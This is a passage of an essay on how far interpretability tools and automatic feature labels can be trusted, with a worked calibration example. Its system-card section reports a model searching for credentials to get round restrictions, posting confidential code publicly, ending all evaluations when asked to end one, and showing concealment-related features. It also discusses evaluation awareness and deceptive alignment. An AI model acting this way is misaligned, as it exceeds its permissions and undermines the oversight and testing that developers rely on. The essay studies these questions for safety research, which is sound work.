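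Colleagues are also less useful as a check if they all start from the same suggestion. One of the researchers read the automatic labels before looking at the examples. For a feature labelled "missing", they searched for examples of that idea, found few and rejected the label. They later noticed that the feature fired on phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision, as they did with two others. Kim and colleagues saw no such effect in the two researchers who formed their own interpretation first. This anecdote is about one person, but it shows that a suggested label can lead to wrong rejections as well as wrong acceptances.

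### Internal features in system cards

Misreadings matter more when a developer relies on internal features to assess a model it is about to release. Anthropic reports such assessments in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and safety test results. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" SAE features and attribution graphs as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour.

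Anthropic's later card for Claude Mythos Preview gives a more consequential example. According to *Section 4a*, part of an outside summary of the card, the model had searched for credentials to get around restrictions and posted confidential code publicly. It also ended everyone's evaluations when someone asked it to end just one. Features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during such episodes. According to the summary, this means the model knew its actions were deceptive. Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the model was trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goals.

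The reckless acts are on record and can be established without an SAE. The claim that the model represented concealment depends on the feature labels being accurate. The claim that it knew it was being deceptive needs more evidence, because a feature labelled "avoiding suspicion" might reflect the model's own aim or might fire on any text that resembles a story about someone hiding something. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by testing the feature on harmless actions described in secretive language and on secretive actions described in neutral language.

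Anthropic had other support for its use of features. *White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the summary, reports that Anthropic used gradients to find features that influenced the output. Guo and colleagues found that gradients predict the effect of removing a feature much better than correlations do, so this is a sensible choice, though it does not verify the labels. *Section 4b* describes an automatic system that sampled transcripts from training and used features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking. The card also included behavioural tests, such as whether the model could carry out a hidden task undetected.

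Anthropic used firmer wording in the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, writing that its interpretability analyses "indicate" that Mythos 5 is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. The card's behavioural evidence was broadly favourable, since Mythos 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in alignment tests and achieved the best result so far on an outside test of resistance to prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads). But Anthropic also reported significant rates of evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test might behave better during it, so the behavioural tests cannot fully make up for uncertainty about the features.

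In September 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Its stated reason was therefore model behavior, not a new interpretation of models' internal features.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of another Anthropic card, argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, though it does not conclude that the model is unsafe. One concern is that most of the evaluating models belong to the same family as the model they assess, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same concern would apply to feature labels if closely related models wrote and scored them.

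### How much to expect from the tools

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has reduced its reliance on interpretations that nobody can check. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's shift from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to judging its work by measurable tasks that stand in for safety goals. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and trying complex ones only when those fail. Researchers can still explore out of curiosity, but the team advises them to set a time limit and then validate what they find on a task.

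*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) supported this position with Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognised that it was being evaluated. In that work, simple steering of the model's activations worked better than complex methods. Judging interpretations by task performance guards against over-trust because a convincing interpretation that does not improve performance gets little credit. But the task may be a poor substitute for the real goal, as it was when crowdworkers predicted an AI's judgements about food instead of making their own.

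Other researchers expect more from interpretability because behaviour can be misleading. Barez and colleagues argue that adversarial testing and training on human feedback do not reliably protect against deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not. Developers who test only the model's outputs might not notice this until it is too late, but they could detect it with a reliable method for reading the model's internals.

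*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) adds that networks may solve problems in ways nobody would think to look for. A small network learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock, by using Fourier transforms. Researchers recognised the strategy only after studying the network. A team that tests only for concepts it already has in mind could miss a similarly unexpected strategy in a larger model.

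One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected more generally to judging research by its immediate use. The commenter argued that it is almost impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will help, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also rejects the pragmatic position, but grants that it is hard to win support for ambitious work when people expect powerful AI soon.

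The two sides disagree more about where to focus effort than about testing. Sharkey and colleagues, who include Nanda, define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. They treat a description of a component as a hypothesis that researchers must still validate. A team on either side could therefore record its predictions and check how often they are correct.

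### Countermeasures tested on people

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three forms of cognitive forcing with 199 people, who had to request the AI's advice, wait for it, or make their own decision first. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than those who do not. An interpretability team could apply this by hiding automatic labels until researchers have written their own, but it should expect them to find this irritating and skip it under pressure.

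A second approach is to give people evidence for and against each possible answer instead of a recommendation. Warren and colleagues call this evaluative AI. In an experiment with exam questions by Palod and colleagues, people who read arguments on both sides accepted fewer wrong answers than people who read only the argument in favour, but they also accepted fewer right ones. The groups were too small to establish either difference. The study by Koriat and colleagues suggests that the reasons against an answer matter most.

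Results from training and feedback are mixed. Crowdworkers who saw the right answer after every book review seemed to get better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Practice with feedback helped much less when people's heatmaps pointed to the wrong part of a curve, and warning videos did not stop radiologists from following wrong suggestions. Feedback can teach people when to trust a tool only if the tool's output contains some sign that it is wrong. Feedback also requires known answers, which an interpretability team would have to get from interventions or planted faults.

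Easy access to evidence may not help the people who need it most. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied on the documents. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tries to correct misreadings by telling people, in conversation, when their conclusion goes beyond what an explanation can support. Most of the test participants were non-technical, and the paper calls for studies with experts.

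### Four checks a team could run

These results suggest four checks for interpretability teams, though nobody has tested whether the checks make teams more accurate or better calibrated.

Interpretability teams could write down their predictions before looking at the results. A researcher who thinks a feature represents flattery could predict whether it will fire on each of 20 new passages, or whether suppressing it will make a flattering reply less likely, and give a probability each time. Chouman and colleagues did something similar for their experiments on GPT-2. They recorded a cryptographic hash of their predictions, a short code that would no longer match the file if anyone edited it. Writing down a prediction may make the researcher more attached to it, so she should also note how it could be wrong.

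Teams can use shuffled labels as a control. A colleague swaps the labels among some features and gives the researcher a mix of real and shuffled ones without saying which is which. If she does as well with shuffled labels, the real labels are not helping her. If she is nearly as confident with them, much of her confidence comes from having any label at all. The colleague should swap labels between features on similar topics, because a cooking label on a feature for legal terms would be too easy to spot.

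Chouman and colleagues' work shows why a control is worth running. Thirty attention heads that their system selected from GPT-2 restored 41% of the model's preference for the right name in a sentence. That result would have looked much more impressive without the comparison to 30 random heads, which restored 23%. With only seven heads, the system's choices restored 3.7% and random heads about 5%.

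A blind second reader interprets the same feature or graph without seeing the automatic label or the first reader's conclusion. A second reading of 40 features would take about 80 minutes at the DECODE reference set's pace of about two minutes per feature. Disagreement suggests that a label needs more tests, but agreement is weaker evidence that the label is correct, because two annotators also found shared patterns in sentences selected by random directions in BERT.

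Finally, the team can give the same question and the same amount of time to someone who sees only the model's outputs. Output-only techniques did best in the largest audit study, so researchers should not assume that internal tools add anything. A fair comparison would include sound models as well as faulty ones and count both false alarms and false clearances. The comparison would roughly double the work of an investigation, so a team might reserve it for conclusions that affect whether a model is released.

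### A worked calibration record

Suppose a researcher makes 40 predictions with real labels and 40 with shuffled ones. Each time she predicts whether suppressing a feature will make a particular answer more or less likely. Both results are equally common, so guessing would be right half the time. Her record is:

| | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 85% | 78% |
| Predictions correct | 26 of 40 (65%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
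| 95% interval for accuracy | 50% to 80% | 35% to 65% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 20 points | 28 points |

The first interval comes from the usual approximation:

$$0.65 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{40}} \approx 0.65 \pm 0.15$$

Her average confidence of 85% is above the whole interval, so her overconfidence is unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the gap could be anywhere from about 5 to 35 points.

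Most of her extra confidence seems not to have come from information in the labels. A guess warrants 50% confidence. She reported 35 points more than that with real labels and 28 points more with shuffled ones, so four fifths of the excess remained when the labels contained no information about the feature.

Her accuracy was 15 points higher with the real labels, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 6 points worse to 36 points better, so it is too early to conclude that the labels helped her. The interval would be wider if many predictions concerned closely related features, because such predictions tend to succeed or fail together.

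Overconfidence of this size matters most when a conclusion depends on several readings. An account of an attribution graph might depend on five independent readings all being right. If each has an 85% chance of being right, the account has a 44% chance ($0.85^5$). If each has a 65% chance, the account has a 12% chance. Until she has more data, the researcher could reasonably treat her "85% sure" as about 65% for similar predictions, but she shouldn't apply the correction to other tools or to much rarer behaviours.

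The team would need about 170 predictions with each kind of label to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points. At two minutes per prediction, the reading would take a little over 11 hours, plus the time to run the interventions. Several researchers could share the work over a few months, as long as they also kept separate records, because one person's overconfidence can cancel out another's excessive doubt in the team's average.
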